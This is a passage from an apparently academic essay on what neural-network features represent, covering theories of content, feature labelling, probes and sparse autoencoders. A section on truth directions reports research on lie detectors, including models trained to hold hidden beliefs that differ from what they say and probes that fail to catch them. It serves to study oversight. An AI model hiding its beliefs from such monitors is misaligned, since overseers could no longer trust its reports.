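- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent Z for some input.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies these criteria to a network whose task depends on whether two faces show the same expression. One internal variable normally correlates with sameness, and it must have the correct value for the network to produce the correct output. When the network treats two different expressions as the same and outputs the wrong label, it is natural to say that the variable misrepresents them, and this misrepresentation helps explain the error.

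Yetman rejects the third criterion. He takes Harding's motive to be that representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure, and he argues that neither does so alone. Someone who always holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost. A driver who stays on the highways will do as well with a map that is right only about the highways as with a perfect one. Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state and cannot be false. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also omits the criterion as redundant for its purposes.

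Yetman's maps show that accuracy and success do not always go together. They do not show that something could represent the streets without being able to misrepresent them, since the highway map is wrong about most of the city. The rabbit label seems to require the possibility of error. If the direction cannot misrepresent a decoy as a rabbit, it is hard to see what would make its content "rabbit" rather than "rabbit-appearance".

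Yetman's own conditions replace the task with a broader kind of behaviour. A state represents z if it carries information about z that the system can exploit, if exploiting that information enables robust z-related behaviour, and if the state has a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A state that meets these conditions for undetached rabbit parts also meets them for rabbits, at least if behaviour related to one counts as related to the other. Yetman leaves open what language models represent and argues only that they represent something.

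### Selection, training and the frog

According to teleological theories, a state represents what natural selection or learning gave it the function of indicating, and it misrepresents when it is active without that thing. These theories treat error as a failure of function. Hearts exist today partly because earlier hearts pumped blood, so a heart that stops pumping has failed at its function. Similarly, neurons in V1, an early visual area of the brain, have the function of detecting edges. Coelho Mollo and Millière say such a neuron misrepresents when it fires without an edge in front of the animal, or fails to fire when there is one.

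The standard test case is the frog. In 1959, Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described cells in the frog's visual system that respond to small, dark, moving objects. These cells help the frog catch flies, but a frog will also snap at a small pellet tossed past it. The frog may have mistaken the pellet for a fly, mistaken it for food, or correctly detected a small, dark, moving object that was not food.

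Teleological theorists disagree about which description is right. Karen Neander held that toads' perceptual states have the function of responding to small, dark, moving objects, and therefore represent such objects. On her view, the toad's perception of a pellet is accurate. Nicholas Shea instead asks why the snapping behaviour became established. Iwan Williams (2025) reports in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that, for Shea, frogs kept the habit because the dark things were flies, or nutritious objects. On this view, a frog that catches a pellet has failed at its task.

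Fodor objected that selection can't distinguish "fly" from "small dark moving thing". If nearly every small dark moving thing in the frog's habitat was a fly, then frogs that caught one also caught the other, and they left the same number of offspring however we describe their prey. Shea's answer seems right but limited, because the two properties do not explain survival equally well. Darkness and motion would not have kept frogs alive without nutrition. But this reasoning also seems to favour "nutritious object" over "fly", since a fly without nutrients would not have helped either.

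Natural selection is less useful for ruling out undetached parts as the content. Suppose a fox has an internal state that helps it catch rabbits. Every fox that caught a rabbit also caught undetached rabbit parts, so no difference between the two could have affected which foxes survived. The best causal explanation might even favour the parts, because the muscle and fat nourish the fox.

For a network, training takes the place of evolution. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. To find the content of the rabbit direction, a teleological theorist would ask which property of the training pictures explains why training kept that direction. If people labelled decoys "not a rabbit", responding to decoys increased the loss, and a later response to a decoy is an error. If the decoys fooled the people who labelled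 them, or if there were no decoys, responding to rabbit-appearance reduced the loss as much as responding to rabbits did.

The disagreement about the frog also applies to the classifier that learned to label snow as "wolf". On a view like Neander's, the state behind the label represents snow, because it reliably responds to snow. On a view like Shea's, one could argue that it represents wolves and detects them badly, because responding to snow reduced the loss only when the picture was labelled "wolf". Two researchers could agree on every fact about the classifier and its training and still disagree about what this state represents.

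A teleological theorist must first decide what a language model's task is. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that few people have heard. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but has succeeded if its task is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), because most people still write "Warsaw". Developers first train a model on next-token prediction, which reinforces likely continuations whether or not they are true. In later fine-tuning, they may reward answers that human reviewers prefer, which makes it more plausible that the task concerns facts. But reviewers can reward only what seems true to them, so the theorist must still decide whether the task is to say what is true or what seems true to reviewers.

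Because these theories make content depend on history, exact duplicates can differ in content. Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a person. This Swampman has no evolutionary past, so his states would have no content, although he behaves just as the person would. Landau and Keren explain that Shea accepts this for the first moments but holds that Swampman's states gain content as he learns from feedback. The same should apply to a network whose weights came from a random number generator and happened to match those of a trained classifier. On a teleological theory, then, a researcher who has only the weights lacks some of the facts that determine content, because those facts include how the network got its weights.

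### Near and distant causes

Several other causes lie between a rabbit and the state it activates, including the light the rabbit reflects and the image on the eye or camera sensor. Each of these also correlates with the state. If the rabbit affects the state only through the image, the state cannot carry more information about the rabbit than about the image. An informational theory that assigns a state the content it correlates with best will therefore favour causes nearer to the state over the rabbit.

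One proposal is that a state refers to the distant object when the system corrects for changes in viewing conditions. Psychologists call this ability perceptual constancy, and Tyler Burge made it central to his theory of perception in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). For example, an object of height s at distance d takes up a visual angle of roughly s/d radians, so a rabbit 0.3 metres tall takes up 0.1 radians at 3 metres and 0.05 radians at 6 metres. A system that multiplies the angle by an estimate of the distance gets 0.3 metres both times. Its state for size therefore tracks the rabbit rather than the image, which has shrunk by half. A simple organism that moves towards brighter light makes no such correction, so there is less reason to think that its states are about anything beyond the light that reaches it.

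The constant state still correlates perfectly with a long list of near causes, such as "an angle of 0.1 with signs of a distance of 3 metres, or an angle of 0.05 with signs of a distance of 6 metres, or ...". A defender of the proposal can reply that the items on this list share only the size of the distant object, so that size better explains why the system groups them together. This seems a good reason to prefer the distant object, though it again relies on explanation as well as correlation.

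Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, points out that Burge explains how sensory states that already have suitable connections to the environment come to represent objects in the world, but not how a system first comes to have such states.

For the rabbit direction, the proposal excludes one version of the appearance reading. If the direction's strength stays constant when the light, distance and angle change, which experimenters can test, then the direction is probably not about one pattern of light. It may still be about rabbit-shaped objects, including wooden decoys. Undetached rabbit parts are harder to exclude. The direction stays active as a rabbit turns and different parts face the camera, so it does not follow any particular visible part, but some undetached part is present the whole time.

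### Similarity of structure

Structural theories hold that internal states represent things when relations among the states match relations among the things. A road map, for example, represents a city partly because distances on the paper correspond to distances between places. Williams's main example is place cells in the rat hippocampus, each of which is most active in one location. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to be strongly connected to each other. According to several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses these connections to find a short path to a goal.

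Such matches are easy to find, because almost any set of states matches many sets of things under some mapping. Structural theorists therefore add that the system must exploit the match. Williams divides this into two requirements. First, later processing must be sensitive to the relations among the states. Slight differences in colour between neurons, for instance, don't count, because later processing doesn't respond to them. Second, the system's success must depend on how well those relations match the relations among the things represented. Distances among activity patterns in a frog's brain might by chance match distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy, but this match fails the second requirement because the asteroids don't affect whether the frog catches flies.

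Some evidence suggests that language models meet the first requirement. Jack Merullo and colleagues (2024) studied models that name a country's capital, and found that certain layers add a particular vector to the activations. When they added the vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" for other countries, the right capital often became the output or at least became more likely, although the vector had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. The second requirement is harder to establish. The arrangement of colour words in a model's activation space partly matches the similarities among the colours themselves, but this may be only because the model relies on patterns in how people use colour words, and those patterns match the colours.

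A structural match also leaves the referent open, as Goldstein and Levinstein concede, because several sets of properties can have the same structure. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) gave a language model sixty examples that paired numerical colour codes with colour names, then tested it on colours from another part of the spectrum. The correct name was among the model's top three answers 34 per cent of the time. When they reassigned the codes so that each name had a new code but the relations among the codes stayed the same, the model scored 36 per cent. When they shuffled the codes at random, it scored 13 per cent. Yetman takes the result as evidence that the model represents the structure of colour space. The result also suggests that this structure fits the reassigned codes as well as the original ones, and that the examples in the prompt determined which codes the model used.

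Structure can still provide some evidence against the reading on which a state refers to an appearance. Whales look like large fish but are more closely related to cows. If a network's states for whales lie closer to its states for cows than to those for sharks, their arrangement matches biological kinds better than it matches appearances. This test does not rule out reference to undetached parts, because whatever makes rabbits similar to hares also makes undetached rabbit parts similar to undetached hare parts. It does not rule out proxy functions either.

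### Referential grounding

Language models trained only on text seem to lack referential grounding, which is whatever connects a representation to the thing in the world it is about, such as a rabbit. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare these models to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to other entries. A model's vectors likewise seem to lead only to other vectors.

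"The Vector Grounding Problem" combines informational and teleological theories to propose two conditions for an internal state to be grounded, meaning that it refers to a thing in the world. The state must stand in a suitable causal and informational relation to that thing, and a history of selection or learning must have given the state the function of carrying this information. The paper argues that some text-only models can meet both conditions, particularly after fine-tuning on human feedback. Images are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. Even a network that learned to predict complete recordings of people's sensory input and movements would not be grounded by that alone, because it would still be trained only on recordings.

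Williams doubts that the informational link is strong enough. A state might correlate with the word "coconut", and the word with coconuts, but people often use the word when no coconut is nearby, as in fiction, plans and false statements. Even if a model meets both conditions for rabbits, it would also meet them for undetached rabbit parts, through the same causal route and the same training. The conditions are meant to establish that a state is connected to the world, and the choice between such closely related referents has to come from the theories they draw on.

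### Words that already refer

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, suggest that a model may not need to establish reference for itself. They rely on externalism, the view that reference depends on a word's history in a community and not on what an individual speaker knows. In one example, Luke, a logic student, has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano. His only substantial belief about "Peano" fits Gödel, but his word still refers to Peano because the community's use of the name goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, their marks would refer to nobody.

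Speakers can also rely on experts. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so "beech" still refers to beeches when that person uses it.

A model is trained on words with histories like these. If the model counts as part of the community that uses them, its word "Peano" refers to Peano even though it has had no contact with him. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to prove that the model belongs to that community. To the objection that a model has no intentions, they reply that Luke also intends to speak of whoever proved the theorem, yet he refers to Peano. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts externalism but suspects that intentions play some role in fixing reference. Luke may at least intend to use the name as other people do, and it is unclear whether a model has even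 that intention.

If the proposal is correct, the model's word "rabbit" refers to whatever the human word refers to. Anyone who thinks people refer to rabbits and not to undetached rabbit parts can say the same of the model's output. Quine would reply that the human word's reference is indeterminate, so the model's is too.

### From output words to internal features

Mandelkern and Linzen's claim is about the words a model produces. They set aside whether the model itself refers, and they do not discuss directions in activation space. A direction has no history of use in a community, since nobody spoke or wrote it before training produced it. The researcher might argue that the direction inherits its referent from the word "rabbit", because training on texts that contain the word shaped the direction, and the direction makes the model more likely to produce the word. But a direction with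 these properties could instead be about the word itself, or about a topic in which the word is common.

The elm example casts further doubt on the inference. A speaker who can't distinguish elms from beeches may have a single internal state for both, something like "large leafy tree". The word "elm" still refers to elms, because the community and its experts maintain the distinction. A language model could similarly have one feature for both trees while its two words refer to different trees. Externalism makes reference easy for words because it doesn't require the speaker to have matching internal states, so we cannot infer a feature's content from the referent of the word it helps to produce.

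Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, makes a related objection. He accepts that a model's words may inherit a connection to things from human use, but argues that this doesn't explain what kind of internal organisation lets the inherited reference guide the model's behaviour. For example, the model has to treat "Paris" differently in a question about the capital of France and in a sentence about Paris, Texas, and the history of the name doesn't explain how it does so. Rhee proposes that reference depends on a "referential profile", a structured pattern of ways to describe a thing, distinguish it from others, correct mistakes about it and identify it again. On his account, human practice leaves traces of such profiles in text, and training turns these traces into numerical relations among weights and activations. He regards features for particular entities as indirect evidence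 for this account, and thinks any reference a model has is derived from human language.

A profile gives the researcher more to look for than a history does. People stop calling the animal on the lawn a "rabbit" when they learn that it is made of wood, so a model that had acquired this part of the profile would treat rabbits and rabbit-appearances differently. Identifying a rabbit again later should in principle distinguish it from its parts, but to use this evidence the researcher would first have to interpret the model's state for "same", and Quine's linguist could not get past the equivalent step.

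## Observing what activates a feature

To find out what a feature is about, researchers usually begin by recording which inputs activate it. They can start from the feature and look for a description that fits its activations, or start from a property, such as whether a picture contains a rabbit, and train a probe to find a direction that tracks it. Both methods measure correlation, so at best they show that the first of Harding's three criteria is met, that the activations carry information about the property.

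### How features get their labels

To label a feature, a researcher runs the network on a large collection of texts or pictures and keeps the inputs that activate the feature most. A person or a language model looks at these examples and writes a short description. Another language model then uses the description to predict which new inputs activate the feature, without seeing the activations. The description's score measures how good these predictions are.

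Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. GPT-4 then estimated from each description how active the neuron would be on every token in a text. Each description's score was the correlation between these estimates and the real activations, with 1 for a perfect match. OpenAI released descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

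More recent work mostly labels the latents of sparse autoencoders, and uses more varied examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the describing model up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quartile of the nonzero activations, which includes weak ones. A different model must then distinguish up to 50 examples that activate the latent from 50 that don't. In a harder version, the inactive examples are texts that activate a similar latent but not this one. If a latent responds only to rabbits, for instance, a text about hares is a better test of the label "rabbit" than a text about tax law.

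Even a label that passes the harder test describes only the inputs. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or adding one to a count of sentences. The label "full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

### Three labels with the same score

Suppose the researcher tests her direction on 200 photographs. In 100 of them, a rabbit sits on a lawn with its ears showing. The other 100 contain no rabbits, rabbit ears or furry things on grass. The counts in this table are invented.

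| Label | Label applies, direction active | Label applies, direction inactive | Label does not apply, direction active | Label does not apply, direction inactive | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | 96 | 4 | 3 | 97 | 96.5% |
| Rabbit ear visible | 96 | 4 | 3 | 97 | 96.5% |
| Furry texture on grass | 96 | 4 | 3 | 97 | 96.5% |

The rows are identical because each label applies to the same 100 photographs. Even if she took 10,000 more photographs of rabbits on lawns, the three labels would still have equal scores.

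Now suppose she adds 20 photographs of a rabbit on a stone floor with its ears hidden behind a bucket, and the direction is active for only 2 of them. The accuracy of "rabbit" falls to 195 out of 220, or 88.6 per cent. The other two labels do not apply to these photographs, so each gains 18 correct predictions, which brings its accuracy to 95.9 per cent. She now has evidence against "rabbit" but still cannot choose between the ear and the furry texture.

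### Labels that looked right

Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that a neuron's apparent meaning can depend on which texts a researcher searches. They collected the sentences that most activated individual neurons of BERT, an early language model, in four different collections of text. The top sentences for neuron 221 seemed to share a theme within a collection, but the theme changed from one collection to another. Across 25 neurons, they found an average of 2.5 patterns per neuron. Random directions in activation space looked about as meaningful as the neurons.

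"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes this illusion to the narrow range of English sentences in any ordinary collection of text and to the geometry of BERT's activation space. If similar sentences lie close together in that space, the sentences furthest along almost any direction will tend to resemble one another. A common theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the direction for that theme.

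In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions more strictly. They randomly chose 300 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, and wrote new sentences containing words that fit each description. The neurons were active for 64 per cent of these words. They also searched a large body of text for whatever activated each neuron, and only half of what they found fitted the description. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and also responded in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

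Among these 300 neurons, the original scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the results of the new test, so they were no guide to which labels were better. Huang and colleagues explain how a false label can get a perfect score. For example, a neuron might activate only on "2000" but have the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The original test used five examples with very high activations and five random ones. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random examples contains it, and so could expose the mistake, is 1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵, or about 0.5 per cent.

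### What newer tests of labels have found

The figures from 2021 and 2023 concern neurons in old models, and labels for sparse autoencoder latents do better on some tests. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) asked a language model to write new texts resembling a latent's activating examples, and checked whether these also activated it. Of 1,347 latents in the model Gemma 2 2B whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (about 6 per cent) were active for at most half of the new texts, and 23 for at most a fifth. These counts exclude rare latents and latents that often stopped activating when the team shortened the text. The failures do not seem to come from badly written texts. People who did not know which kind of text they were judging rated 79 per cent of 62 texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared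 with 83 per cent of genuine activating texts.

A latent that fails to activate on some relevant texts may still have a high label score, because the scoring examples come from texts that did activate it. According to *DECODE* (2026), some latents seem to track a concept but have arbitrary exceptions, where another latent activates instead. Researchers who score each latent separately will not notice these exceptions.

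Labels may also be too coarse. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 latents that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 latents, although the experts' notes said that some of these were active mainly in algebra or scientific writing. McCann concludes that a correct label may fail to identify a latent. A shared label is not always a mistake, since two latents could have the same content. But "plural nouns" leaves out the algebraic or scientific context that the experts noted for some of these latents.

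McCann also cites Heap and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights and obtained label scores similar to those for trained networks. A good label score therefore does not even show that the network learned anything about the labelled property.

The scoring itself can be flawed. In a test called fuzzing, a language model reads a description and a text with certain tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied 1,001 such tests from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. The site usually crops each activating text to 17 tokens centered on the token with the strongest activation, so that token is ninth. A rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on activating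 and inactive texts) of 0.979. The language models that read the descriptions scored 0.838.

Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were marked, and the rule's score falls to 0.880 under a different assumption about the inactive texts. He also found little sign that the language models had used this shortcut. His result shows that a rule can score highly on these tests without any information about the feature, so scores need to be compared with those of such rules. He then cut texts at random positions to remove the clue. One model's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it received the right descriptions, and at 0.013 when it received descriptions of other features. The descriptions therefore contain some information about what activates the features, although the correlation is modest.

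### What a probe's accuracy measures

To train a probe, a researcher adjusts a list of weights w and a number b until σ(wᵀh(x) + b) is close to each input's label, 1 or 0. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. She then tests the probe on inputs it was not trained on, and its accuracy is the share it classifies correctly.

High accuracy means that a simple calculation on the activations can predict the labels, at least for inputs like those in the test. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used this method to read many properties from language models, including syntactic categories and sentence length. Barez and colleagues caution researchers to consider carefully what the presence of such information shows. The network may never use the information, or the probe may have learned to detect a different property that occurred in the same inputs.

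A classifier that confused wolves with snow is a well-known, deliberately built example of the second problem. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They ran the photographs through an existing image network and trained a simple classifier on the activations, much as one trains a probe. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

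They then showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Eight answers were correct. The two mistakes were on a wolf without snow and a husky with snow, the cases that separate the two readings. Only 12 students mentioned snow or the background as a possible explanation, and 10 trusted the classifier. After the students saw which parts of each picture had influenced the answer, 25 mentioned snow and only 3 still trusted the classifier. The ten answers already contained evidence against "wolf", but more than half of the students did not notice it.

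The same paper contains an example that nobody had set up in advance. A classifier trained to distinguish messages about Christianity from messages about atheism was correct for 94.0 per cent of new messages from the same online discussion groups, but for only 57.3 per cent of web pages about the same subjects. It had relied partly on clues such as authors' names and message headers, which predicted the subject only in the original groups. Removing many of these clues lowered accuracy on the messages to 88.6 per cent but raised it on the web pages to 69.0 per cent. A researcher who tested only on new messages from the same groups would have chosen the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

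### The search for a truth direction

If a model had a direction for truth, an auditor could compare its output with what it internally represents as true. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell looked for such a representation in 2023. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes how they gave true and false statements to two language models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, and trained small neural networks, called probes, to classify the statements from the activations in five layers. They trained the probes on five topics and tested them on a sixth to make sure the probes had not just learned facts about one subject. The probes classified the statements with high accuracy.

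Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that does not need labels, called contrast-consistent search. They turn each question into two statements, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No", and train a probe p to give each statement a probability of being true. Since exactly one of the two is true, the probabilities should add up to 1. The probe learns by minimising this quantity:

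[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features other than truth would have this consistency. Without using the correct answers, their method found directions that could be used to answer yes-or-no questions.

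However, a probe that always gives 1 to the "Yes" statement and 0 to the "No" statement gets a perfect score whatever the question is. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method therefore removes the typical difference between "Yes" and "No" statements before training the probe. The method then assumes that the most prominent remaining difference is knowledge, which may be false.

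In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar and colleagues showed that arbitrary features satisfy the consistency condition. For example, a probe could give 1 to "Yes" when a question mentions an animal and 1 to "No" when it does not, with 0 for the other answer. Its probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms are 0. A probe that reverses every answer of a perfect truth probe also has a perfect score. The proof shows that consistency is not evidence for truth over other equally consistent features. It does not show that Burns and colleagues had found something other than truth, because a linear probe can learn the animal rule only if the network's activations encode it in a suitable form. Farquhar and colleagues found that methods of this kind pick out whichever suitable feature is most prominent.

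Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann criticised the probes trained with labels. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger and colleagues, 2024) reports that Azaria and Mitchell used only affirmative statements and that their classifier failed on statements containing "not". Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifier had learned something that correlates with truth in the training examples but not elsewhere.

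A probe trained only on simple affirmative statements may not distinguish truth from familiar association. "Paris is in France" is true, and its two names occur together in text more often than those in the false statement "Paris is in Japan". In "Paris is not in France", truth and association predict opposite answers, because the statement is false but the names are still strongly associated.

In reply, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark changed the training data in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They also introduced a simpler way to find a direction, mass-mean probing, which takes the difference between the average activations for true statements and for false ones. As Bürger and colleagues report, a linear classifier trained on affirmative and negated statements about one topic also worked for other topics and for types of statement absent from its training data. A classifier trained only on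 affirmative statements still failed on negated ones. Marks and Tegmark also changed activations along the direction, and concluded that sufficiently large models represent truth linearly.

This ruled out the simple association reading, but it left other readings that agree with truth on both affirmative and negated statements, such as "what most people would accept" or "what the character the model is playing would accept". Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested the last of these in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They asked three language models to play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight probes they tested did badly, particularly when the true and false answers came from the same character. By contrast, if true answers come from an ordinary prompt and false ones from a conspiracy theorist, a probe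 can do well just by detecting the conspiracy theorist.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that differ from what they say, and verified these beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Two kinds of activation probe that had worked on models instructed to lie were much less accurate on these models. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. The networks may still have a truth direction that the existing probes miss.

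### What observation can exclude

Two readings of a feature are harder to tell apart by observation when they rarely differ in the sample. If they differ for a fraction ε of the inputs, their accuracies can differ by at most ε, because they make the same prediction for the rest. In the invented example, "rabbit" and "rabbit ear visible" differ for 20 of the 220 photographs, or 9.1 per cent, and their accuracies differ by 7.3 percentage points. If they differed for only one photograph in a thousand, their accuracies could differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is easy to miss or dismiss as noise.

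It therefore helps to look separately at the inputs for which the readings differ. A researcher can learn more from twenty photographs of rabbits with hidden ears than from a million ordinary photographs of rabbits on lawns. Ordinary data may contain very few such cases, so experimenters often construct them. They cannot do this for rabbits and undetached rabbit parts, because ε is always 0.

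## Splitting features with sparse autoencoders

A probe finds a direction for a property that the researcher chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations. Its latents depend on the size of the dictionary, and even on the random numbers that training starts from, although many researchers hoped they would be the network's own features. A researcher who finds a "rabbit" latent in one dictionary may find several narrower latents in another, or nothing similar.

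### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write them as follows:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations from one layer of the network. The encoder turns it into f(x), a list of each latent's strength. Each row of W_enc is a pattern that the encoder compares with x, and b_enc helps set how close the match must be. In the simplest design, σ replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either inactive or has a positive strength. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. The decoder multiplies each direction by the latent's strength, then adds the results and a constant, b_dec, to produce x̂, an approximate reconstruction of x.

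Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce a loss:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x))

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, where S is often the sum of all the strengths (the L1 penalty), so it is small when only a few latents are active. The number λ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. TopK designs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest latents for each input.

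The penalty is necessary because a dictionary usually has many more latents than the layer has units, so there are countless ways to write x as a sum of directions. Researchers prefer sums with few terms because they expect only a few concepts to apply to any one input. The loss doesn't depend on what the network later does with x. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues treat this as an advantage in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), because they can then use a latent's later effects as an independent check.

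### The blue square

The penalty can favour a dictionary that doesn't list the network's own parts. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example from the interpretability researcher Lewis Smith. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction of length 1. The six directions are perpendicular, and a picture of a blue square produces the activation x = blue + square.

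A dictionary with six latents, one for each of three colours and three shapes, rebuilds x from two active latents of strength 1. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, rebuilds x from one. This "blue square" latent has the direction (blue + square)/√2, which also has length 1, and is active with a strength of √2, or about 1.41.

| Dictionary | Latents | Active for a blue square | Reconstruction error | L1 penalty |
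|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2λ |
| Combinations | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries rebuild the activation perfectly, so training favours the one with the lower penalty, which is the dictionary of combinations. A dictionary with only six latents cannot list all nine combinations, but a larger one can. With fifty colours and fifty shapes, a dictionary of 100 latents could list each colour and each shape separately, and one of 2,500 could list every combination.

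The example assumes that colours and shapes always have the same strength. If a picture could be slightly blue but very square, the single latent would not rebuild x exactly, because its direction contains blue and square in equal amounts. Real activations do vary in strength, so the pressure towards combinations is weaker than the table suggests, though still present.

### What happens as dictionaries grow

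Bricken and colleagues first described feature splitting in a very small language model, with a single layer of 512 neurons between its attention block and its output. They trained dictionaries of different sizes on these neurons' activations. In the dictionary with 512 latents, one latent was active for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three base64 latents. One was more active on letters and another on digits. The third puzzled the team until they noticed that it responded to base64 strings that decode to readable text. The dictionary with 16,384 latents had many more base64 latents.

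Some of these divisions follow differences that affect the model's predictions. The digit latent makes another digit less likely as the next token, because two digits in a row would normally form a single token. A general latent for "the" in mathematical writing raises the probability of words like "denominator" and "theorem", while a narrower latent from a larger dictionary, for "the" in machine learning texts, raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier".

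Splitting can also happen without any such difference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes an artificial case in which a random dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower loss than the best dictionary of two, although the data contain no finer categories for the extra latents to represent. The original study also reported splitting in GPT-2 Small, but the review found no study showing that the resulting latents have separate causal roles. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning cannot avoid splitting hierarchies, so splitting is not evidence that networks lack general categories.

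*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines another cause of splitting, features that need more than one dimension. Suppose a network represents which way a rabbit is facing as a point on a circle of radius 1, and only one latent may be active at a time. Eight latents spaced evenly around the circle leave some points 22.5 degrees from the nearest latent's direction, with an error of sin 22.5°, or about 0.38. Sixteen latents roughly halve the largest error, to 0.20. A larger dictionary will therefore split the circle into smaller segments, although the network has no boundaries there.

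Leask and colleagues studied dictionary growth more systematically to test whether sparse autoencoders find canonical units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into simpler features). In their first method, stitching, they moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. They used eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

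To decide which latents to move, they calculated the cosine similarity between directions, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. In GPT-2, they called a latent novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Adding novel latents tended to reduce the error, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 latents has a latent for "make sure", and the closest latents in the dictionary with 768 have a similarity of only about 0.3. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 were novel. Adding the others tended to increase the error, because the stitched dictionary counted the same information twice. Replacing their counterparts in the smaller dictionary with them reduced the error on average.

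Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in the smaller ones, as one would expect if they were combinations of those latents. In the colours and shapes example, the "blue square" latent has a similarity of 0.71 to both "blue" and "square".

Their second method was the meta-SAE, a small sparse autoencoder trained on the directions in another dictionary instead of a network's activations. They applied one with 2,304 latents to a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152. It rewrote each direction in that dictionary as a sum of about four of its own, on average. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into components for "scientist", "Germany", "famous person" and words that start with a capital E, among others. Given only descriptions of a latent's components, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

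Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives canonical units, and recommend choosing the size that suits the task. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55.47 per cent of the variance in the directions, and the rest could include something specific to Einstein. The experiment therefore shows that many latents share components, but not that they are only sums of those components.

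### Absorption

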